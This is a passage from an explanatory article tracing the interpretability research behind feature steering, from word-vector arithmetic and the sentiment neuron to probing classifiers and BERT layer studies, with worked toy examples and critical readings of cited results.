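# Reading the Hidden Activations of Transformers: The Research That Led to Feature Steering

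## Hidden activations and directions: the background

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. It does this through dozens of layers of arithmetic, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. These are hidden from users, who see only the input and output text, but interpretability researchers record them and try to work out what they represent.

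In feature steering, a researcher finds the pattern of activation that goes with a concept, then adds more of that pattern or removes it while the model runs. This changes the output without rewriting the prompt or retraining the model. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) divides the procedure into identifying how a model represents a concept and then using the result to control the model. To find the pattern for honesty, for example, a researcher can run a model on instructions to be honest and on instructions to lie, record the activations, and take the difference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to two older practices, arithmetic on word vectors and the use of probes, which are classifiers trained on a network's hidden layers.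 Most of that older work was intended only to read activations.

### From tokens to next-token scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the arithmetic for transformers that generate text from left to right, such as the GPT models.

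The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own row in a large table called the embedding matrix. That row is a vector, a fixed-length ordered list of numbers. "The film was" becomes three vectors, and the vector for "was" does not yet contain any information about films.

A transformer's layers add context to each token's vector. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. For every token, the attention block computes a weighted sum of information from that token and the ones before it. This is the only step that moves information between positions. The feed-forward block handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Researchers call the outputs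 of the non-linear function "neurons".

Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

- x_mid = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)
- x_new = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

(Most models also rescale the vector on its way into each block, which the formulas leave out.)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's original embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. Whatever one layer adds therefore stays in the stream until a later layer adds its negative. The paper reports hints that some neurons and attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) do this. All the layers share a limited number of dimensions. The stream has hundreds in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, but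 a single feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole space of the residual stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically. So there is little reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream, such as coordinate 412, to mean anything by itself, and it is more natural to look for meaning in directions. A single neuron is more likely to have a single meaning, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately.

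After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector of the final token by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

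Some recent models, including the V4 models from DeepSeek (2026), replace the single stream with several parallel ones. At each layer, one learned set of weights combines the streams into a single input vector, another spreads the layer's output back over the streams, and a mixing matrix blends the streams with each other. The matrix has no negative entries, and each row and column sums to one, which keeps the signal from growing out of control over many layers. Mixing also leaves the sum of the streams unchanged, so only the layers' outputs change that sum. But each layer's input is a weighted combination of the streams, with weights that vary with the text, and anyone adding a vector has to choose which streams to add it to. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. Researchers have begun to adapt. *How Does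 mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) measures how widely the layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash read from and write to the streams, and whether the streams hold distinct contents.

### Reading, adding and projecting out

A direction is a vector of length one. Suppose, for example, that a toy model with a two-dimensional residual stream has processed "The film was". The last vector in the stream is h = (3, 1), and a researcher believes the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) stands for positive sentiment.

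To read the concept, the researcher takes the dot product of the two vectors, multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and summing: 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. This number, the projection of h on v, measures how far h extends along v.

Adding two units of v to h gives h + 2v = (3 + 1.2, 1 + 1.6) = (4.2, 2.6). Because v has length one, the projection onto v rises by exactly two, to 4.6.

Projecting out v means subtracting the part of h that lies along v. That part is 2.6v, or (1.56, 2.08), which leaves (1.44, -1.08). The projection is now 0, and the part of h perpendicular to v is unchanged. The amount to subtract depends on the activation. If the projection were -1, for example, we would add v.

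We can see what happens to the output by giving the toy model a vocabulary of two words, "good" with the unembedding column (1, 1) and "bad" with (1, -1).

| Activation | Vector | Projection on v | Score of "good" | Score of "bad" | Probability of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 2v added | (4.2, 2.6) | 4.6 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 99.5% |
| v projected out | (1.44, -1.08) | 0 | 0.36 | 2.52 | 10% |

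In the bottom row, removing positive sentiment made "bad" the likely word rather than making the toy model neutral. A projection of zero is neutral only if neutral sentences have a projection of zero, which the arithmetic does not guarantee.

The toy edit is also easier to follow than a real one because it comes right before the unembedding. Researchers usually change a vector somewhere in the middle of the network, so many non-linear steps lie between the change and the next token. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* contrasts this difficulty with word vectors, which map straight back to words. In practice, researchers have to run the model to see what an edit does.

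A linear classifier is a direction plus a threshold. It multiplies an activation by a vector of weights w, adds a constant b, and outputs "yes" if the result is above zero. With w = (3, 4) and b = -10, the activation h gives 9 + 4 - 10 = 3, so the output is "yes". Since (3, 4) is five times v, this classifier is equivalent to checking whether the projection on v is greater than 2. Training a classifier on labelled examples, such as positive and negative reviews, is therefore one way to find a direction.

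A gradient gives the change in an output per small change in each coordinate of the activation, and its dot product with v gives the rate of change along v. The gradient of the score of "good" is (1, 1), so the score rises by 1.4 per unit of v. The gradient correctly predicts that a step of two units raises the score by 2.8, from 4 to 6.8. For probabilities, the gradient is accurate only for small steps. At h, the probability of "good" rises at a rate of about 0.17 per unit of v. For a step of 0.1, the gradient predicts a gain of 1.7 percentage points, and the true gain is 1.6. For the full step of two units, it predicts a gain of 34 points, which would raise the probability from 88% to over 100%, while the true gain is 11. Steering seldom uses steps small enough for the gradient to predict the change in probability accurately.

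All of this is useful only to the extent that concepts lie along directions, a claim called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis from a weak one. The strong form is that every feature a network uses is a direction, where a feature is a property that the network represents, whether or not humans have a name for it. This form looks false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, has a lot of evidence behind it but is nearly impossible to refute, since its defenders can always say that a failed case was not one of those features. Lee, Canby and colleagues recommend specifying the model, layer, feature and dataset in every such claim. That seems right, and it means that finding a direction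 in one model doesn't show that another model has it.

### Readable, used, steerable

"The model represents sentiment" can mean several things, and much of the later dispute is about which one an experiment has shown. A concept such as sentiment is readable if a classifier can recover it from the activations. It is used if the model's own output depends on it. It is steerable if changing the activation along its direction changes behaviour in the intended way.

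The toy model shows that a concept can be readable from the activations without affecting the output. The scores of "good" and "bad" always differ by twice the second coordinate, so the first coordinate has no influence on the choice between them. Suppose the first coordinate tracks how formal the text is. Formality can then be read perfectly along the direction (1, 0), but the model doesn't use it here, and adding ten units along that direction leaves the probability of "good" at 88%. For this reason, Ferrando and colleagues treat an accurate probe as evidence only of a correlation. Lee and colleagues build the same distinction into their definition. A representation has formed if some linear map predicts the concept with an error below a stated tolerance. To show that the model uses it, a researcher must alter the representation and get the matching change in the output.

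Use and steerability are different claims, but they are harder to tell apart because the usual test for both is to intervene and observe the result. If the second coordinate equaled 1 for every sentence given to the toy model, it would play no part in how the model treats one sentence differently from another, yet pushing it to 2.6 would still raise "good" to 99.5%. Conversely, a model can use sentiment even when v is a poor direction for steering it. Adding 2v also raised the first coordinate from 3 to 4.2. In a middle layer, where later computations may draw on formality, that change could make the text stiff as well as kind.

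A robotics experiment shows how much reading and steering can differ in a real network. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a transformer that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They used a linear probe on an early layer to read task progress, the share of the job still to do, and it reached an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). Then they changed the object named in the instruction, for instance from a pear to an apple, and kept the images the same. The probe's output hardly changed, so it had probably relied on a visual cue rather than the instruction. They call it "weak decodability" when a probe can predict progress on ordinary data, and "strong decodability" when its output also responds correctly to changes in the input. When they retrained a probe at a later layer with swapped instructions,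 all labelled as no progress, it responded to the wording, but R² fell to 0.33.

Bhardwaj and colleagues then tested whether they could steer the model by changing a probe's reading. To move the reading to a target value, they subtracted the current reading from the target, divided by the squared length of w, and added that multiple of w to the activation. (For a vector of length one, like v, moving from 2.6 to 4.6 means adding 2v.) They used this formula to inject a fifth of a task's worth of progress at the first layer of the language backbone. The readings of probes at later layers did not change, and the robot's actions came no closer to the demonstrated actions from that later point in the task. They conclude that task progress is readable but not steerable, and they describe steerability as a test of whether the model uses the signal. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because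 they injected along only one probe's direction, at one layer, in five demonstrations, and the model may well track progress in some other way.

A steering test can also fail because the dose is too small. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear map recovered a true-or-false fact from a model's activations with a perfect score of 1.000. Adding the fitted direction at doses of up to 8.6% of the residual vector's typical length had no consistent effect on truthful answers in two variants of the model, but a larger dose might still have one. In one of the variants, the rate of truthful answers was already zero, so the test could have detected only an increase.

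The choice of layer also matters. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that takes in text, sound and images. Probes trained on sound and images detected emotion in text best at the last of the model's 28 layers. Adding a direction for joy at that layer raised the joy that a separate classifier detected in the output by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, no more than a random direction did. Adding joy directions at four earlier layers together raised it by 0.55. The paper presents this as a 26-fold gap, but that figure compares adding a direction at one layer with adding directions at four. Adding one at layer 18 alone raised the score by 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.31.

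## 2013–2018: word-vector arithmetic and single neurons that track a concept

In 2013, four years before the transformer, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig described how to change a meaning by adding and subtracting vectors that each stood for a single word. For *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, they took the vectors from a recurrent language model, a network that reads text in order and updates one internal state as it goes. Its input layer holds a vector for every word in the vocabulary, much like a transformer's embedding matrix. When they subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and added the vector for "woman", the result was very close to the vector for "queen".

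If king - man + woman is near queen, then queen - king is near woman - man. A single vector, called an offset, could therefore represent the change from male to female for any starting word, and a researcher could measure it on one pair of words and apply it to others. Lee and colleagues think this result probably helped make the idea of linear representations prominent.

Researchers test the arithmetic with questions of the form "a is to a\* as b is to what?". They compute b + (a\* - a) and choose the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result, since the result almost never matches a word's vector exactly. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Using 1,600-dimensional vectors, Mikolov and colleagues answered 39.6% of their grammar questions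 correctly. Their vocabulary had 82,000 words, so a random guess would almost never be right. Vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older method based on word counts, reached at most 16.5%.

### The words that the test leaves out

The usual search for the word nearest to king - man + woman excludes those three words from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed the input words as answers. The nearest word was then the starting word ("king" in this example) in 93% of cases and the added word ("woman") in 5%.

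A toy vocabulary shows how vectors can pass the usual test anyway. Let man = (1, 3), woman = (1, 3.5), king = (4, 1), queen = (4, 3) and palace = (4, -3). The offset from man to woman is (0, 0.5), but the offset from king to queen is (0, 2), which is four times as long. The table gives cosine similarities for three landing points.

| Calculation | Landing point | king | queen | palace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
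| king + (woman - man) | (4, 1.5) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| king alone | (4, 1) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| king - (woman - man) | (4, 0.5) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

"King" is the nearest word in every row. If we exclude "king", "man" and "woman", the nearest word is "queen" in every row, including the last, where the arithmetic moves away from "queen".

Linzen tried the same shortcuts on real word vectors. For plurals, taking the nearest neighbour of b gave the right answer 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it still worked 45% of the time. A high score on plurals may therefore mean only that "bananas" is close to "banana".

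The offset did contribute something, though. With one set of vectors, the full method scored 60% overall, against 24% for the nearest neighbour of b and 31% for a method that ignored only a. A second set gave better evidence for consistent offsets, even though the full method scored only 53% with it, because the two shortcuts reached just 11% and 12%.

Linzen also reversed the questions. A constant offset should work equally well in both directions, but accuracy fell from 69% to 17% on US cities and their states, and from 90% to 53% on common capitals and their countries. The first drop is compatible with a constant offset because a state has many cities, but the second is harder to reconcile with one because each country in the set presumably has one capital.

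How similar do two offsets have to be for the arithmetic to work with no words excluded? Suppose that every word vector has length one. The landing point is then closer to b\* than to b only if

(a\* - a) · (b\* - b) > ½ |b\* - b|²

In other words, the known offset must move the point more than halfway along the line from b to b\*. If the two offsets have the same length, the angle between them must be under 60 degrees. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) breaks down the score in a similar way and concludes that the offsets in the standard questions are not similar enough to support the arithmetic, and that this is not because the offsets are small.

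Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, illustrate how much offsets vary. They tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" with the offsets of ten other pairs, such as "tell" and "retell". Only "apply" and "reapply" gave the right answer. The other nine gave "marries", "marrying", "fiancée", "betrothed" or "eloped". The distance between "marry" and "remarry" was the same in every attempt, so the failures must come from differences between the offsets.

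A method called LRCos did much better than the offset of a single word pair on a test of 98,000 questions. It trains a classifier to distinguish many words of the wanted kind, such as "sister", "wife" and "woman", from random words, and then looks for the word closest to "king" that belongs to that class. Allowing the input words as answers made no difference to its accuracy. The vectors therefore contained the information, but the single-pair offset was a poor way to extract it. LRCos works best when the answer lies close to the starting word, and it cannot handle relations such as synonymy, where the answers have nothing in common.

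The evidence therefore supports a more modest claim, that some relations have a roughly consistent direction in some sets of vectors. Results also depend heavily on the choice of questions. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a popular set of vectors, scored 75% on an early analogy test and under 30% on the larger one that Rogers and colleagues used. Results for later transformers are similarly uneven. In the studies Lee and colleagues list, researchers found directions for gender, plurality and the step from country to capital in LLaMA 2 7B, but not for the relation of part to whole. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found linear representations for relations between words that often occur together, such as country and capital, but none for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive.

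The arithmetic also worked on images. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015), Radford, Metz and Chintala tried it on a generator, a network that turns a vector of random numbers into an image. They took input vectors that produced smiling women, subtracted vectors for women with neutral faces, added vectors for men with neutral faces, and got smiling men. Single examples gave unstable results, so they averaged three vectors of each kind before subtracting.

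### Random directions in a vision network

Word vectors and the generator's inputs both enter a network at its first layer. To study hidden layers, vision researchers usually took one neuron at a time, found the images that activated it most, and looked for what those images had in common. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested whether this method depended on using single neurons. If φ(x) is the vector of activations for image x, the activation of neuron i is the dot product of φ(x) with a vector that has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. They replaced that vector with a random one, v, and picked the held-out images with the highest φ(x) · v.

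The random directions looked just as meaningful. In a network trained on handwritten digits, one of them picked out 2s with a loop at the lower left. The same happened in AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual neurons, and they cited the word-vector results as a stronger example.

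But the researchers judged rows of pictures by eye, and it is easy to find something in common among a row of 2s. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) replaced that judgement with a score, the overlap between the part of an image where a unit is active and the part that shows a given concept. Rotating AlexNet's space of activations, so that each new coordinate mixed many old ones, lowered the scores significantly. If random directions were as good as neurons, the scores should have stayed about the same. For most concepts, the best single neuron also matched the concept better than the best mixed coordinate did.

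This is good evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' claim about random directions. It is weaker evidence about directions in general, because the neurons were compared with directions produced by a random rotation, not with directions chosen to fit a concept.

### The sentiment neuron

One of the best-known single neurons in a language model comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent model on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. The model reads one byte (roughly one character) at a time, and after each one it updates its 4,096 units and predicts the next byte. Training took about a month on four graphics processors, without labels showing which reviews were favourable.

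Radford and colleagues then tested what the units had learned. They ran labelled reviews through the model, recorded all 4,096 values after the last byte of each review, and trained a linear classifier on them. They used an L1 penalty, which penalises the size of the classifier's weights and pushes most of them to zero. A few dozen labelled sentences or fewer were enough to match some earlier systems trained on thousands. One unit stood out among those the classifiers relied on.

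The distribution of this unit's final values on IMDB film reviews had two separate humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A threshold on this one number classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly. A classifier using all 4,096 units got 92.88%, and the best system of the time, which was trained specifically for the task, got 94.09%. Within a review, the unit's value rose and fell with the sentiment of each passage.

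The other 4,095 units add little once the classifier has the sentiment unit. Radford and colleagues infer that this single number holds almost all of what the model retains about sentiment, but the other units would also add little if many of them held copies of the same information. A classifier trained on the other units alone would have distinguished the two possibilities.

The paper calls it an open question why sentiment collects in one unit, but offers two partial answers. First, tracking sentiment greatly helps the model predict the rest of a review. Second, the model is a variant of the LSTM, a recurrent design whose gates multiply the state one coordinate at a time, which may encourage the network to represent concepts in single units.

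The researchers also controlled the model's output by fixing the unit's value at 1 or -1 at every step of text generation, and the reviews came out positive or negative to match. This is very close to what steering does now, but the evidence was a table of ten random samples, five for each setting. The samples at 1 included praise for a hammock as the best ever, and those at -1 included a complaint about a blank package with no barcode, but three of the five samples at -1 also opened with praise. Radford and colleagues acknowledge the mixture and suggest that it may reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones.

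The same imbalance makes the positive samples hard to interpret, because a model trained mostly on favourable reviews would write many of them even if no unit were fixed. The negative samples are more persuasive, but the table doesn't show how often the method worked, or compare the results with those from an unmodified model or from fixing another unit at the same values.

### Setting neurons in a translation model

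Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) counted their successes in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained recurrent models to translate United Nations documents from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, with three models for each language. The layer they studied had 500 neurons.

They first looked for important neurons without using any labels. Their idea was that separately trained models should come to depend on similar properties, so a neuron that matters in one model should have a counterpart in another. One of their measures gives each neuron the highest correlation that it has with any neuron in any other model:

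MaxCorr(neuron i) = the largest |correlation(neuron i, neuron j)| over all neurons j in the other models

To check the ranking, they set neurons to zero and measured the drop in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Zeroing the top 50 neurons of an English–Spanish model lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3. Some of the highly ranked neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence. Others were active inside brackets or distinguished present-tense from past-tense verbs.

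For the control experiment, however, they did use labels. They tagged words for tense, number or gender and found the neurons whose values best predicted the property in the translation. Then they overwrote those neurons at the chosen words, before the model began to write its translation, with the value

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ - μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the neuron's average value for the starting property, μ₂ is its average for the target property, and β sets the strength of the change. At β = -1 the neuron takes the target property's average value, and more negative values of β push it past that average. The method uses a difference of means, as in the honesty example of modern steering, but applies it to one neuron at a time.

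Tense was the easiest to change. Setting one neuron turned past into present for 67% of the words and present into past for 49%, and the best setting lowered BLEU by about 2 points. Of the present-tense words, 42% ended up with a translation that had no tense, and only 8% simply stayed in the present. Setting five neurons changed number in at most 37% of cases and gender in at most 21%, and changing more neurons did not help. Bau and colleagues suspect that the model spreads number and gender over more neurons than tense.

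The neuron's value mattered here too. The model normally translated "The interested *parties*" into Spanish as "Las partes interesadas". Setting a grammatical-number neuron to 0.125 at the word "parties" gave the singular "La parte interesada", with the article and adjective correctly changed to match. Setting it to 0.5 gave "Gran útil", which is singular but means roughly "great useful".

### Neuron or direction?

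A neuron is a direction, the one along its own coordinate. These studies left open whether the concepts in a network tend to line up with the directions of its neurons. In the review model, sentiment apparently did. Word vectors gave no reason to expect this, since rotating them all together changes nothing, as with the residual stream.

In the translation models, modifying one neuron was enough to change the tense of most past-tense sentences. Bau and colleagues also ranked directions, which are combinations of neurons, by how strongly they correlated between two models. Removing the top five lowered the BLEU score by 15 points, about as much as zeroing 50 neurons. These directions mostly identified specific words, so they were important but not easy to use for control.

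Directions later became more popular than single neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives a main reason: many neurons respond to several unrelated things, but researchers can often find a combination of neurons that encodes a single feature. The right direction is harder to find than the right neuron, however. Radford and colleagues had 4,096 units to choose from and could look at the weight on each, while the same space contains infinitely many directions. Researchers usually find one by training a classifier on labelled examples.

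## 2015–2019: classifiers that read concepts from hidden layers

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out formally what goes into training and testing such a classifier, or probe:

- f is the original model, which maps an input x to an output. Its developers trained it on a dataset D_O.
- f_l(x) is the activation of layer l for the input x.
- g is the probe, which maps f_l(x) to a prediction of some property z, such as whether a noun is plural.
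- D_P is the probing dataset, in which every input x comes with the correct z.
- PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P) is the probe's score, such as the share of new examples that it labels correctly.

Researchers freeze f while they train the probe g. If f also changed, it might learn the property from the labels, and the score would no longer measure what f represented beforehand.

The score depends on all four items in the brackets, and it means little without a comparison. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8. If 85% of the nouns in D_P are singular, a probe that ignores the activations and always answers "singular" gets 85% right. Researchers therefore compare a probe's score with the score from always giving the most common answer, from a probe on simpler vectors, or from a probe on a copy of f with random weights.

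### An image network, block by block

Belinkov traces the method to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. They wanted a more detailed evaluation than the usual one, which measured how well a larger system performed using the vectors.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear classifiers, which they called probes, on every layer of image networks. One of these networks was ResNet-50, which names the main object in a photograph. Like a transformer, it has blocks that add their output to their input.

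They ran labelled photographs through the trained network and recorded the output of each of its 16 blocks. The first block produces 256 grids of numbers, called channels, and each number in a grid corresponds to one region of the photograph. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel into a single number. That gave them a vector h of 256 numbers per photograph for the first block, and longer vectors for later ones. For each block they then trained a separate linear probe:

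predicted probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

W has one row of weights and b has one constant for each object category. Training adjusts W and b to raise the probability of the correct category. The researchers then tested each probe on photographs that weren't used to train it.

| Position in ResNet-50 | Channels | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 1% |
| Block 1 | 256 | 6% |
| Block 3 | 256 | 12% |
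| Block 7 | 512 | 24% |
| Block 8 | 1,024 | 23% |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 49% |
| Block 14 | 2,048 | 59% |
| Block 16 | 2,048 | 69% |

Accuracy rose at almost every block, and the only drop was a single point, between blocks 7 and 8. The number of channels also grows with depth, which gives later probes more features to use, while pooling reduces the input to three numbers, one per colour. But this can't explain the whole rise, because the number of channels stays at 1,024 from block 8 to block 13 while accuracy more than doubles.

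Alain and Bengio explain the rise by noting that a probe measures how easy the information is to use. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so it cannot add information about the photograph, but it can make the existing information easier to use. They illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but nobody could quickly spot a lion in it.

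Probes can also do well on an untrained network. In a small network for handwritten digits whose weights were still random, probe error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in later layers. A high score is therefore weak evidence that training produced the representation, unless the same probe does much worse on an untrained copy of the network.

### Sentence vectors and recurrent networks

Language researchers were meanwhile building systems that turn a whole sentence into one vector, but they knew little about what those vectors contained. Adi and colleagues tried to predict simple properties from the vectors, such as sentence length. Conneau and colleagues (2018) assembled ten such tests, including ones for sentence length and the tense of the main verb.

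Hupkes and colleagues (2018) probed recurrent networks that process nested structures, and called their probes diagnostic classifiers. They reasoned that if a network computes or keeps track of some information, a researcher should be able to extract it from the network's internal state. They also took low accuracy as a sign that the information is absent. This second inference is riskier, because a different kind of probe, or the same one trained on more examples, might have succeeded. Adi and colleagues were more careful, concluding from a failed probe that the vector does not encode the property, or at least not in a useful way.

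### Grammar and meaning in the layers of BERT

BERT, which Google released in 2018, soon became the most heavily probed transformer. Unlike the GPT models, it reads the words on both sides of each position, and it was trained mainly to fill in missing words. BERT-base has 12 layers and 768 dimensions, and BERT-large has 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions.

Programs for analysing language traditionally labelled each word as a noun, verb and so on, then worked out the grammar of the sentence, and only then dealt with meaning. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order. The eight tasks included parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (whether "she" refers to "the chef", for example). The probe received only the vectors of the words in question, so any information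 about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

A separate probe for each layer would miss information that is spread over several layers. Tenney and colleagues instead trained a series of probes for each task. The first had access only to layer 0, the word embeddings before any context. The next had a weighted average of layers 0 and 1, the one after that an average of layers 0 to 2, and so on, with weights that the probe learned. The gain from layer l is the improvement when the probe gains access to it:

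Δ(l) = Score(layers 0 to l) - Score(layers 0 to l - 1)

They then averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by its gain:

expected layer = sum of l × Δ(l) / sum of Δ(l), for l from 1 to the last layer

Suppose a model has three layers, and the probe scores 60 with layer 0 alone, then 80, 84 and 90 as layers 1, 2 and 3 are added. The gains are 20, 4 and 6, so the expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 6) / 30, or about 1.5. The measure leaves out whatever the probe can predict from the word embeddings at layer 0, which matters for parts of speech because 89% of the tags were already correct there.

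Across the layers of BERT-large, parts of speech appeared first, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order was much the same in BERT-base. Information about grammar tended to be concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over most of the network.

Individual sentences did not always follow the order, and a label that depended on meaning could become stable before a simpler one. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on BERT-base first labelled "toronto" as a place. According to Tenney and colleagues, the probes identified "toronto" as the thing being smoked by layer 2 or 3, and the place label changed to an organisation, the sports team, between layers 3 and 7.

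### How firm is the order?

*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) re-examined these results and a similar study by Jawahar and colleagues (2019), which had run Conneau and colleagues' ten tests on each layer of BERT-base. The table lists the highest-scoring layer for each test.

| Test | What the probe predicts | Type | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | The number of words | Surface | 3 |
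| Word content | Which word from a list is in the sentence | Surface | 4 |
| Tree depth | How deeply nested the grammar is | Syntax | 6 |
| Top constituent | The main phrases of the sentence | Syntax | 7 |
| Bigram shift | Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | Syntax | 9 |
| Subject number | Singular or plural subject | Meaning | 6 |
| Object number | Singular or plural object | Meaning | 7 |
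| Tense | Tense of the main verb | Meaning | 9 |
| Coordination inversion | Whether two joined clauses have swapped places | Meaning | 9 |
| Odd man out | Whether a word is out of place | Meaning | 12 |

The two surface tests peak early. Without them, the order is hard to see, because the syntax tests peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, as do four of the five tests of meaning. Niu and colleagues measured the match between the best layers and the supposed order with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.60 for all ten tests and 0.27 without the surface tests. Small differences in score can also change which layer is best. For tense, the scores at layers 6 and 11 differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

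The results of Tenney and colleagues hold up better, but only on one of two measures. The expected layers of their eight tasks correlated with the traditional order at 0.93. Estimating where each task's information lies from the weights that the probes gave to the layers produced a correlation of only 0.32, which could easily be chance with eight tasks. Niu and colleagues also noticed that the largest gain came in the first four layers for every task, and in the first layer for six of them.

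A task can therefore have a late expected layer because its gains are spread across many layers, even if they don't peak late. If a task improved by the same amount at each of 24 layers, its expected layer would be 12.5, though nothing special happens in the middle of the network. Niu and colleagues argue that the data fit another account equally well, in which BERT processes surface form, syntax and meaning in parallel through all its layers, with meaning spread most evenly.

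The choice of test sentences also affects the results. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) reproduced the original measurements on BERT-base and sorted the examples by context length, the number of words that the relevant part of the sentence spans. For several tasks, including dependencies and coreference, the expected layer rose as they included longer examples.

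Differences in length can reverse a comparison between tasks. When Slobodkin and colleagues compared examples of similar length, dependencies had a lower expected layer than names of people and places at every length. When they compared long dependencies (nine words or more) with short names (three to five), dependencies had the higher expected layer. By varying the mix of lengths for each of seven tasks, they could produce 196 rankings of the tasks in the same model. The data still ruled out most of the 5,040 possible rankings, but a claim that BERT handles one task before another needs to control for length.

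These objections cast doubt on the finer ordering of syntax and meaning across layers, and therefore on the idea that each layer does the job of one stage in a traditional program. They don't affect the finding that surface information appears in early layers.

### A parse tree as a set of distances

The probes described so far predict one label at a time. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) asked whether a model's activations contain the entire grammatical structure of a sentence.

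Linguists draw that structure as a parse tree, in which lines connect each word to the words that depend on it. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an article that accompanied the paper, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" and "was" are next to each other in the sentence, but the path between them in the tree runs through "to", "ran" and "chef", so they are four steps apart. "Chef" and "was" are one step apart, since it is the chef who was out of food.

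If we know the number of steps between every pair of words, we can redraw the tree by connecting all the pairs that are one step apart. (The directions of the lines are a separate matter.) So the tree would be present in the activations if distances between the words' vectors matched distances in the tree. Hewitt and Manning didn't expect this to hold for the full vectors, which must encode much besides grammar. They looked for a matrix B that keeps only the relevant part. For two words with activations h_i and h_j, the probe's distance is

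d² = |B(h_i - h_j)|² = (h_i - h_j)ᵀ BᵀB (h_i - h_j)

where ᵀ marks a transpose. B is the only thing the probe learns. Training minimises the gap between d² and the number of steps in the tree, averaged over all pairs of words in a sentence and added up over many sentences. One matrix has to work for every sentence.

Hewitt and Manning found that the squared distance worked better than the distance itself, and left the reason open. Geometry suggests one. Suppose that "was" sits at the origin and that each step in the tree moves one unit in a new direction, perpendicular to all the others:

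- was = (0, 0, 0, 0)
- chef = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- ran = (1, 1, 0, 0)
- to = (1, 1, 1, 0)
- store = (1, 1, 1, 1)

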